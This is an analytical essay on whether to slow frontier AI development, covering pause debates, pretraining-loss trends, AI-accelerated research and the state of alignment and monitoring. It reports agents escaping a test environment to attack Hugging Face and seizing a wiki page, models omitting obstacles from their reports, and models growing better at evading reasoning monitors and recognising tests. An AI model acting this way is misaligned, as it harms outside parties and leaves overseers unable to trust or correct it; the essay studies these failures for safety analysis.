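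The critics are partly right, because new models bring new problems. Pachocki says that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning. Researchers could hardly have studied this problem in older models that lacked the ability.

Critics of a pause believed that nearly all the risk of catastrophe came from abrupt progress, in which a new system is far more capable than the trusted systems that should help to check it. They expected progress to be gradual by default, since each further improvement takes much more computing power, and they feared that a pause would make it abrupt by creating an overhang. But if AI agents greatly speed up AI research, an abrupt jump could come even without a pause, so the fear of such jumps is also a reason to pace development. It is still a reason not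 to end a long pause all at once. Agents could make a sudden end more dangerous by finding better training methods in small experiments while large training runs are banned.

The third worry, about where the work would go, covers several predictions, and they depend on different features of a pause.

| What the critics predicted | What the prediction depends on |
|---|---|
| Illegal labs rent hardware in countries that have not paused | Whether those countries have enough of the right chips |
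| The least cautious researchers join foreign labs | How much research still needs people, and how much needs only agents and computing power |
| Other governments spend more on AI in order to leap ahead | Whether they are close enough to catch up |
| Safety researchers need official permission, which slows them down | How legislators write the exemptions |
| Companies exploit the definition of a frontier model | Whether the definition uses a crude measure, such as the number of parameters |
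| Enforcement gets harder as hardware gets cheaper | How long the pause lasts |
| Ending the pause becomes a partisan issue, or a cause of conflict between countries | Whether everything hangs on one decision to end it |

AI agents weaken the second prediction, because a researcher who emigrates matters less if agents in data centres do most of the work. They may strengthen the first, because an illegal lab would need fewer skilled people.

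Supporters of restraint answered that the critics were attacking a pause almost nobody had proposed. The supporters wanted governments to first monitor large computing clusters and enforce existing law, then negotiate international limits. The critics replied that nobody can assume those negotiations will produce an agreement. That is a fair reply, and it favours starting with measures that are useful even if the negotiations fail, as monitoring probably is.

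Most of these arguments are against a pause that is local, badly drafted or ended abruptly. The point about trial and error could apply to any slowdown, but it would defeat the case for a well-designed one only if alignment research slowed down about as much as capability did, which in the linear model means that α is close to zero.

### A pause that never ends

A successful pause might be worse than a failed one, because it could last indefinitely. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett (2023) estimated a 10 to 50% chance that society will legally hold back advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

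He saw three ways this could happen. Governments might ban the technology outright, regulators might make the rules so strict that they amount to a ban, or governments might keep extending a temporary pause. In 2011, for example, Germany suspended nuclear power for what was meant to be three months, and the suspension became part of a permanent exit. He expected a temporary pause on AI to be extended by default, because nobody knows how to prove that a system which might hide its intentions is safe. People would also grow more afraid of the jump at the end of the pause the longer it lasted.

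Barnett thought that maintaining a slowdown for more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he said he was uncertain. A country that abandoned the slowdown might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Governments have failed to get rid of tax havens, even though a country gains much less by becoming one.

Breaking the rules would also become steadily cheaper. Barnett used an estimate of the human brain's computing power to reckon that it should eventually be possible to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost around $1 million in 2023. MIRI's draft treaty sets its limit at the same number of operations, so a limit that looks very strict now might eventually allow the kind of training it was meant to prevent.

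The price of computing has halved every two to three years since 1945. If a ban on making chips raised prices elevenfold, this trend alone would cancel the increase in seven to ten years. Barnett also cites an estimate that every nine months, better algorithms halve the computing power needed for image recognition. Together the two trends would cancel the increase in about two years. A serious ban would try to slow both trends, but to stop algorithms from improving, governments would have to police experiments and publications that people ordinarily regard as free speech.

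To show where enforcing a pause could lead, Barnett quotes Bostrom's description of a surveillance system. Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. Computers scan the recordings for forbidden activity, and officers follow up. Barnett fears that the distrust this creates would outlast the pause, much as decades of communist rule still affect how people in eastern Germany vote.

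A rough calculation shows how much depends on the probabilities. Suppose a worldwide pause would remove a share r of a risk p of AI catastrophe, but would raise the chance of permanent tyranny by q. If the two outcomes are equally bad, and nothing else matters, the pause is worth having only if

rp > q

One critic in the 2023 debate put the risk from AI at 1 to 2%, and the chance of tyranny under an effective worldwide pause at roughly 30 to 40%. On these estimates, even a pause that removed all the risk from AI would add far more risk than it removed. But if the risk from AI is 20%, a pause would halve it, and the chance of the pause leading to tyranny is 2%, then the pause removes ten percentage points of risk and adds two.

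It is easy to overstate q, which is the *increase* in the chance of tyranny from a pause. That chance is not zero without a pause, because AI is a powerful tool for surveillance and lets rulers depend less on other people's cooperation. Readers of Barnett's essay also objected that people and governments would almost certainly abandon a pause before accepting this much surveillance. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's population already lives in closed autocracies. That shows tyranny is common, but a worldwide pause would also need the consent of countries that are not autocracies.

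In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith shares the concern about concentration of power, which is one of his main worries about international restraint. But he says it applies less to a company that slows down alone, since the pressure to centralise comes mostly from having to restrain others. He is also comparatively optimistic about ordinary regulation within a country. If a company's work carries a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he thinks it reasonable to require a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight. Treaties and inspectors already provide some regulation between countries without a world government.

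Barnett was unsure about a brief pause, and sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems. His argument is a serious problem for a halt that must last decades, but it has little force against limiting the pace for a few years, provided the limit does end. His German example is a reason to write an expiry date into the law, although a legislature can extend that too.

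### A technology like electricity

Other opponents of a slowdown reject the premise that AI is moving too fast. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI should be seen as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, rather than as something like a separate species. In their view, a new invention changes society only after people have turned it into products, learned to use them and reorganised their work around them, which they think will take decades for AI. Because people can influence that process at every stage, they think the speed of progress in the laboratory matters much less than it seems to.

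*AI as Normal Technology* recommends policies that build resilience, making society better able to withstand accidents and misuse. It prefers this to nonproliferation, the attempt to keep powerful AI in few hands, arguing that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. The paper also stresses that AI can be controlled in many ways besides alignment, such as audits, fail-safes, and giving each system access only to what it needs.

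The progress of 2026 has not changed Narayanan's mind. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July speech to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example from recursive self-improvement. He supported this with measurements of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Their accuracy had risen sharply, but their reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points.

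An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time on 70% of tasks, in which case a company can give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, in which case the company can hardly let it do anything important unsupervised. Narayanan found that none of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these two cases.

Narayanan takes recursive self-improvement seriously but doubts that it leads automatically to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A new medical treatment often needs 10 to 15 years of clinical trials, however clever its inventor. When Anthropic published figures in September on how much of its work AI was doing, he replied that automating tasks is very different from automating a whole process, and that neither guarantees faster progress. He expected that even if AI did every task people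 could specify, humans would still be needed for the hard-to-define work between those tasks. His own team had found that AI agents lacked creativity and judgement in open-ended research, but he didn't rely on this finding because those limits might soon disappear.

Narayanan welcomes the human bottleneck because it gives people points at which to oversee the process. He thinks a fully closed loop, in which AI improves itself without people, could destroy this balance. He called such a loop arguably "a much more important and tractable target for regulation" than computing power or superintelligence. So a well-known sceptic of runaway AI is willing to restrict the development that Pachocki and Amodei also fear most, but he opposes treating all progress at the frontier as an emergency.

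Slow adoption of AI does not delay all of its harms. Hugging Face had not adopted OpenAI's agents when they broke into its systems from outside. Someone who wants to release a pathogen does not need to run the clinical trials that delay a cure. The sceptics may well be right that hospitals and law firms will take decades to change, but we could infer little from that about how long an agent takes to attack a hospital's computers.

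*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) distinguishes the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. People who expect superintelligence within a few years may be wrong about the timing and still right that AI will take over much of the work of improving AI. A longer timetable makes the alignment problem less urgent but does not remove it.

Resilience also takes time to build. Companies have to replace insecure software, governments have to train inspectors, and hospitals have to plan for failures. Slower frontier AI development would give them more time. Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong objection to restraint that leaves a few companies in sole control of powerful models, but limiting the pace need not do that, and it could even advance their priorities.

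### Growth and the American position

Accelerationists believe that faster technological growth is the greater good, and that anyone who wants to slow it down should have to justify that. Barnett gives the economic argument for this view, though he does not oppose all regulation. AI could substitute for human labour, so the effective number of workers could grow enormously, and many economic models imply that people could become several orders of magnitude richer. AI might also bring cures for ageing and disease, and people would have to wait longer for these if AI were delayed.

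People concerned with the long-term future usually answer with Bostrom's argument that a delay of over ten million years could be justified if it lowered the risk of extinction by a single percentage point, because so many people might one day live. Barnett identifies four assumptions behind this argument: that two galaxies full of people are twice as good as one, that people alive today are morally replaceable, that a delay does not change how good the eventual civilisation will be, and that the distant future counts as much as the present.

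Barnett's best objection is that delay can also put human values at risk. Many people fear AI because they think these values are fragile and hard to pass on to a machine. If so, they should also expect the values to drift over a very long wait. This is a good argument against waiting a million years. It is much weaker against the slowdowns anyone is likely to adopt, since a delay of five years would leave little time for drift.

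The growth argument also depends on better models producing growth quickly. Narayanan, whose scepticism about runaway AI otherwise supports the case for keeping up the pace, believes that AI's economic potential already exists and that people will realise it gradually over a couple of decades, even if models stop improving. If he is right, slowing frontier development would reduce growth much less than accelerationists suppose. In *Stop!* (2026), the technology investor Geoff Ralston uses a similar point to argue for stopping. He accepts that there may be short-term economic pain, but thinks developers could spread the benefits of existing AI and build specialised systems, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, without pursuing self-improvement.

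Pure accelerationism opposes even a well-designed slowdown, which makes sense only if the danger is very small or speed has almost no effect on it. Growth that ends in a catastrophe is worth little even to someone who cares only about growth. Barnett does mention an economic analysis by Chad Jones, which suggests that a surprisingly high risk of extinction may be acceptable in exchange for getting AI sooner. Such analyses show how heavily the benefits can count, but whether to slow down still depends on how much risk a delay would remove.

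Amodei values the benefits of AI highly and still wants to go slower. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that Amodei still thinks a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable" and believes AI can be built safely. Lifland, whose AI Futures Project wants a pause as soon as possible, replies that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown. He does not think developers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. Both men accept that AI could bring great benefits, so they disagree mostly about how hard alignment is.

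In autumn 2026 the US administration expressed hope for growth from AI and confidence in the companies developing it. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that President Trump vowed on 29 September not to "stifle" a technology that he says will eclipse the Industrial Revolution. The same day, six leading companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House, and Trump praised their "tremendous self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Basu adds that Trump increasingly sees American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

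Self-policing has an advantage because companies understand their own models better than any regulator does and can act faster than a legislature. But that day the *New York Times* also reported, according to Basu, that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A company that heeded every warning would still face competitors that might not, which is why the employees who signed the July statement asked for government help. The administration's position therefore leaves a company free to slow down but does little to keep it from falling behind competitors that don't. The accord mentions future "laws or regulations", so the administration has not permanently ruled out stricter rules.

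### Better models for defence

Pachocki wants AI to slow down, but he regards the need for defence against hostile agents as the strongest reason not to. He expects agents to be able to break into all but the most secure computer systems. Some people will train agents to do harm, and he warns that such an agent may go well beyond what its operator intended. He believes defenders have a "narrow window" in which to use the best available models to secure critical systems. Later they will need AI that can stop hostile agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection.

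Recent events give his argument some support. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #197* that three US government bodies issued a joint statement in early December about advances in breaking cryptography. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz thinks that some of AI's new abilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies did not have a large lead. If attackers had found such weaknesses first, nobody would have issued a warning.

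But the same episode shows that finding a weakness is only part of defence. The companies were asking people to install a kind of protection that already existed. Replacing the encryption in banks, hospitals and government offices takes money and staff, and a smarter model can help with only some of that. While defenders are still installing earlier repairs, faster AI development may mainly add to their backlog.

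A defender's lead over attackers matters more than its absolute level of capability. Suppose defenders lead by 0.5 units of capability in the linear model. If everyone advances at 1 unit a year, defenders have six months to repair the weaknesses they find with their models before attackers can find them too. If everyone advances at half that speed, defenders have a year. But if only the defenders slow to half speed, attackers catch up after a year. And if attackers get their models by stealing them, say six months after each one appears, a general slowdown gives defenders no extra time.

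The argument is therefore strongest against a slowdown that restricts careful developers but not attackers. It is much weaker against one that applies to everyone, particularly if defenders can use new models before the public. The argument supports developing a more capable model when defenders face a specific threat that existing models cannot handle, which is a narrower justification than the general one companies might like to give.

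Another difficulty is that the AI Pachocki says defenders need must be aligned as well as powerful. A system that protects a power grid or a bank in real time needs extensive access to it. If developers rush to build the system before they know how to align it, they may give that access to an AI that nobody can trust. Pachocki seems to recognise this, since he says confidence in safety must limit how far developers scale up their models. He leaves open what defenders should do if attackers obtain dangerous models before anyone knows how to make a trustworthy one.

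## Is capability outrunning alignment?

The claim that capability is outrunning alignment can mean that developers have already built systems they cannot make safe, or that capability is improving faster than safety. Either can be true without the other. A single accident can show that a system was unsafe, but showing that the gap is growing requires measurements over time. Researchers can measure capability much better than alignment.

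### How perplexity works

In November 2026, OpenAI published the *perplexity* of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). AI companies usually keep these figures secret, and OpenAI released them even though doing so gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Perplexity is a score of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Developers measure it after *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous amount of text.

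Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The tester does the same for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the results. If the n correct tokens had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then

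L = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)/n

L is the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, so perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. A lower loss is better, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

The table converts some of OpenAI's values given in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

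| Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the correct token | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | A model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | about 50% | The range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities |

An increase from only 37% to 47% separates an early chatbot from a model that does original mathematics. Much of any text is easy to predict, so the later gains probably come from tokens that require real understanding, such as the next step in a complicated argument. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's comment that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Developers can therefore use loss to track how fast models are improving, but not to tell how close they are to dangerous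 abilities.

### The acceleration of 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits one straight line to the period before February 2026 and another to the period after it. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year in the first period and about 0.156 a year in the second, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 would take around three years at the earlier rate and five or six months at the later one.

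The factor of seven is uncertain. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR puts it anywhere from four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend. Progress in the earlier period was also uneven. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as much as the slow trend would produce in more than three and a half years. Mowshowitz points out that there was then little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The factor therefore largely compares 2026 with a long plateau.

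gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that this plateau may explain the sudden fall. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once the company had fixed its problems, it could apply the accumulated ideas and computing power in quick succession. gw does not claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation. If it is right, the fall should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog, whereas if the cause is that AI now speeds up AI research, the fall should continue or get steeper.

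Anthropic's figures give some support to gw's explanation that OpenAI was partly catching up after a plateau. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in December, and Techkoll reports METR's view that this loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Part of the difference may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026. With no plateau to catch up from, Anthropic would be expected to accelerate less, and it did. But the two companies used different test data, so nobody can compare the curves directly, and catching up would not explain why Anthropic's progress accelerated at all.

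Some doubts concern the measurement itself. OpenAI used text from its own codebase and admits that the sample is small. According to Mowshowitz, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out. OpenAI tested every model on the same text, so an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all the scores together and would not by itself bend the curve. It would be more worrying if recent models did better on OpenAI's code for reasons unrelated to their general ability.

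OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, with GPT-4o in 2024, and the figures may not correct for this. Suppose a passage has 1,000 tokens and a model predicts it with a loss of 0.91 per token. If a new tokenizer divides the same passage into 900 longer tokens, an equally good model will have a loss of about 1.01, because each token carries more information. An uncorrected change would therefore hide real progress and make the plateau look flatter than it was. It could exaggerate the contrast with 2026, but it could hardly have caused a fall that began almost two years later.

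### What other measures show

Loss does not measure anything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149.

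Models often seem to become more capable even when their loss doesn't improve. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov studied reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, capability scores rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models overall (95% confidence interval: 35 to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models. If it does, their capability could keep improving at about half the usual rate while loss stays completely flat.

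Broader measures did accelerate, but at a different time. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. The group's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's *time horizon* is how long a person takes to do the software tasks that an AI completes in half of its attempts. Its growth became 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and came during OpenAI's plateau in pretraining.

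Loss fell sharply in 2026, but these indices show no similarly large change. Three METR researchers tentatively suggest, according to Techkoll, that models also differ in how well they use additional output, for example to reason at length before answering. Getting better at this can raise test scores even if loss barely changes. OpenAI's progress may have come mainly from longer reasoning up to 2025 and more from pretraining since then, which would explain why its overall progress was fairly steady.

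The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist gives a related reason for caution in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's scores on Epoch's index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but the frontier's overall rate of progress did not double twice. Both companies may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning, Anthropic later than OpenAI. Many people instead attribute Anthropic's speed-up to coding agents that help with its research, but OpenAI had a similar speed-up before agents were good enough to help much.

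Even the capability scales do not have equal steps. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated METR's time horizons using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. It found that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A steady exponential rise in time horizons could therefore reflect uneven progress in ability.

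Capability is clearly growing fast, but the evidence for a sevenfold acceleration comes from one company's loss on one small dataset. More of the evidence points to a doubling of the pace, at different times in different companies. This uncertainty could shrink or grow. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

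### How much AI speeds up AI research

The case for slowing down depends heavily on recursive self-improvement, so it matters how much AI research is already automated. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The estimated rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

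Researchers differ widely in how much they use these agents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that in mid-August the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on them, and the top tenth at least $7,000. The research organisation used 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. But people still set priorities and judged results, and researchers handed very little high-level planning to the agents.

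None of these figures is a measure of how much faster research is going. Suppose agents could do a share s of all research work instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed. Research would then go at most

1/(1 − s)

times as fast. At s = 0.23 the limit is 1.3 times, and at s = 0.46 it is about 1.9 times. OpenAI's success rates are not shares of all research work, so this is only an illustration. It does show why forecasts differ so much. At s = 0.9 the limit would be ten times, and at 0.99 a hundred, so people who expect the last human tasks to disappear soon will predict an explosion from data that others find unremarkable. Experiments also take time and computing power, however clever the agents are. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company itself wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent use.

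In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The model Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

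In an interview published in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. That could be consistent with a flat trend if each advance is harder to find than the last, because AI may then have to do more and more of the research just to keep progress steady. It's also possible that the company's view changed, or that he spoke more loosely in an interview than he would in a report. In any case, heavy use of AI in research has not yet produced a visible acceleration at every leading company.

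### What has improved in alignment

Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given, from value alignment, whether it acts on good principles in unfamiliar or adversarial situations and when its instructions conflict. Most commercial work needs goal alignment, because a coding assistant that ignores instructions is of little use. Value alignment matters more for preventing disasters, and it depends on *generalisation*, how a model applies what it learned in training to new situations. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, and thinks nobody is likely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

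There has still been real progress on alignment. He reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because of methods OpenAI had long been working on. This is a developer's assessment of its own product, but he is otherwise frank in the essay about what the company cannot do.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported more specific evidence from experiments on older versions of the company's model, Claude. They trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, then tested how it behaved when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on this test fell to about zero. Training models on stories of AIs behaving well also helped, as did training them on documents about Claude's constitution, which states how Claude should act and why. When the researchers trained a model directly on cases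 like those in the test, its test score improved but its behaviour in separate audits did not.

This is encouraging because advising someone else is quite different from being tempted oneself, so the model had learned something fairly general. The failure of direct training is less encouraging, because a developer who looked only at the test score would have thought that both methods worked.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team was less hopeful, writing in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two findings are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues showed that some kinds of training generalise and Lindsey was describing what often happens. Together they suggest that developers know some methods that generalise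 but cannot yet rely on any given method to do so.

Progress on alignment can also stall while models get more capable. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in OpenAI's coding tool greatly reduced these omissions but did not change the models' underlying tendency to make them.

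### Why monitoring is getting harder

If developers cannot predict how a model will generalise, they need to watch what it does. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) says that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. For this method to work, developers reward the model for good results but deliberately do not judge the reasoning that leads to them, so training gives the model no direct incentive to keep a bad intention out of its reasoning. Pachocki says OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model from users mainly to protect that reasoning from such judgement in the long run.

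Pachocki thinks this method is becoming less reliable partly because models are increasingly able to manage without written reasoning. Another reason is that models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. Developers have to supervise many of those exchanges, which makes it harder to separate what they judge from what they leave alone. His third reason is that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Pachocki calls GPT-6 Astra better aligned, but the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor* concludes from OpenAI's safety documentation that monitoring is substantially less effective for Astra than it was for Sol.

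The decline appears to have continued. According to its documentation, which Mowshowitz quotes in his November review of the model, GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors in some tests. These tests measure whether a model can evade a monitor, not whether it is inclined to. But monitoring is supposed to protect against models that developers have wrongly judged to be aligned, so an ability to evade it matters even in a model that seems aligned.

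Better pretraining is one reason that monitoring a model's written reasoning has become less reliable, so the fall in loss matters for safety as well as capability. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps leaves less reasoning to inspect. Pachocki hopes researchers can restore some of the lost reliability, for instance by training monitors that have access to a network's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. He still expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly serious bottleneck for AI progress.

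### The Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face. Kahn describes this as an autonomous cyberattack, meaning that no person directed the agents.

Pachocki treats the incident as an example of how training can fail to generalise. The agents still followed the rule against manipulating people, so they evidently retained some restraint and were not trying to do as much harm as possible. But they had learned that rule without the broader principle behind it. Lindsey found much the same weakness in attempts to shape Claude's character.

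The incident was also a failure of containment, since a testing environment is meant to let a model fail without affecting anyone else. OpenAI had encountered a milder version of the problem shortly before. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures that pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests based on these failures, improved the model's alignment and began to monitor whole sequences of actions. It then restored limited access.

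Supporters of continued progress say developers should make AI safe in this way, by finding faults in real systems and repairing them. In July, the fault appeared during internal use, so OpenAI had time to repair it before many people depended on the model. In the Hugging Face incident, another company had already been attacked by the time developers learned of the problem. Learning from mistakes is safe only while the mistakes are small, and more capable agents make larger ones.

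One incident cannot show a trend. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many agents ran without trouble for each one that misbehaved, and developers do not always report what goes wrong. Kahn mentions that OpenAI had failed to disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a page on a German wiki. A rise in known incidents could therefore reflect more agents, worse behaviour or more reporting by developers.

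### The missing unit

Ideally, researchers would measure capability and alignment in the same unit to determine whether capability is growing faster. They have imperfect scales for capability, but no scale for alignment that most of them accept.

Researchers have tried to measure safety with benchmarks, as they do capability. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) examined whether these benchmarks measure anything other than capability. It reduced each model's results on capability tests to a single score, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated closely. This could happen if, for example, a test of honesty asks about common misconceptions. A model that knows more will score better on such a test, even if it is no more willing to tell the truth when a lie would be useful.

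The same correlation might be evidence that safety improves automatically with capability (in the linear model, that β is high). This is probably true for some faults, since a model that understands instructions better will make fewer innocent mistakes. But if a benchmark mainly measures knowledge, a rising score is little evidence about faults that more knowledge doesn't fix.

Capability tests have an advantage over alignment tests, because a model that solves a hard problem must be able to solve it, whereas a model that behaves well in a test may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, it will misbehave in 8% of all tests. If its successor recognises 60% of tests and still misbehaves in 10% of the cases it takes to be real, it will misbehave in only 4% of all tests.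 If the successor instead misbehaves in 8% of all tests, its rate of misbehaviour in cases it takes to be real has doubled to 20%.

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing that it was being evaluated, so its alignment may have declined even though its scores stayed roughly the same. There may also have been no decline, because a model can notice a test and still behave as it otherwise would.

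Rare failures are hard to measure even when models do not recognise tests. If a developer runs 3,000 independent tests and sees no serious failure, it can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, agents doing a million tasks a day could fail seriously a thousand times a day. This estimate also holds only if the tests resemble real use, which they did not in the case of the failures OpenAI described in July.

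### Comparing them anyway

A rough comparison is possible by asking how much harm to expect, rather than how aligned a model is. Let N be the number of tasks that AI systems carry out in a year, r the chance of serious misbehaviour in each, d the share of misbehaviour that monitoring stops in time, and h the average harm when it doesn't. The expected harm in a year is

N × r × (1 − d) × h

Safety keeps up with capability if expected harm does not grow. Suppose alignment research halves the rate of misbehaviour per task, while the number of tasks quadruples and monitoring stops 80% of misbehaviour instead of 90%. The share that gets through has doubled, so expected harm is four times as high even though the models are better aligned. If research had instead cut the rate to a tenth, expected harm would have fallen by 20%.

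Nobody has published reliable values for all of these quantities, but it is fairly clear which way each is moving. OpenAI's use of agents is growing rapidly, so N is rising. According to Kahn, GPT-6 Astra was the first model the company rated a "critical" cybersecurity risk, so the possible harm is rising too. Monitoring of reasoning is getting less reliable, which lowers d unless other safeguards make up for it. Only r seems to be improving, but the evidence comes from tests that models increasingly recognise as tests. Safety is keeping up only if serious misbehaviour is getting rarer fast enough to outweigh all the other changes, which is possible, but the developers have not shown that it is happening.

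Capability has improved while monitoring of reasoning has worsened, so the gap between them has widened. If both had improved, comparing their progress would require a common unit.

The evidence about where things stand today is also fairly strong. In Carlsmith's terms, some systems have already left their developers' safety range, because they did serious things that tests had not predicted and containment did not prevent. This does not show that today's models are close to causing a catastrophe, or that every commercial model is unsafe for ordinary work. Better containment would arguably have stopped the attack on Hugging Face without any advance in alignment, but containment protects against known abilities, and OpenAI's agents had already exceeded what the company was prepared for.

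Developers could make it much easier to test whether the gap is widening by publishing how often their agents misbehave in real use, what share of examples planted by outsiders their monitors catch, and how both figures change from one model to the next. If misbehaviour kept falling faster than use and potential harm grew, and monitors regained their reliability, the case for slowing down would lose much of its factual basis. The leading companies now publish detailed figures on how fast their agents do research, so they could presumably count those agents' failures as well.

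## How much safety does extra time buy?

If capability is outrunning alignment, the benefit of a slowdown depends on *safety productivity*, or how much a given amount of safety research lowers the risk from later systems. Nobody has measured it. A short delay could remove most of the danger if safety productivity is high, but if it is near zero, a delay could do harm because people would spend longer living with AI systems that are already dangerous.

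### The risk of waiting and the risk of advancing

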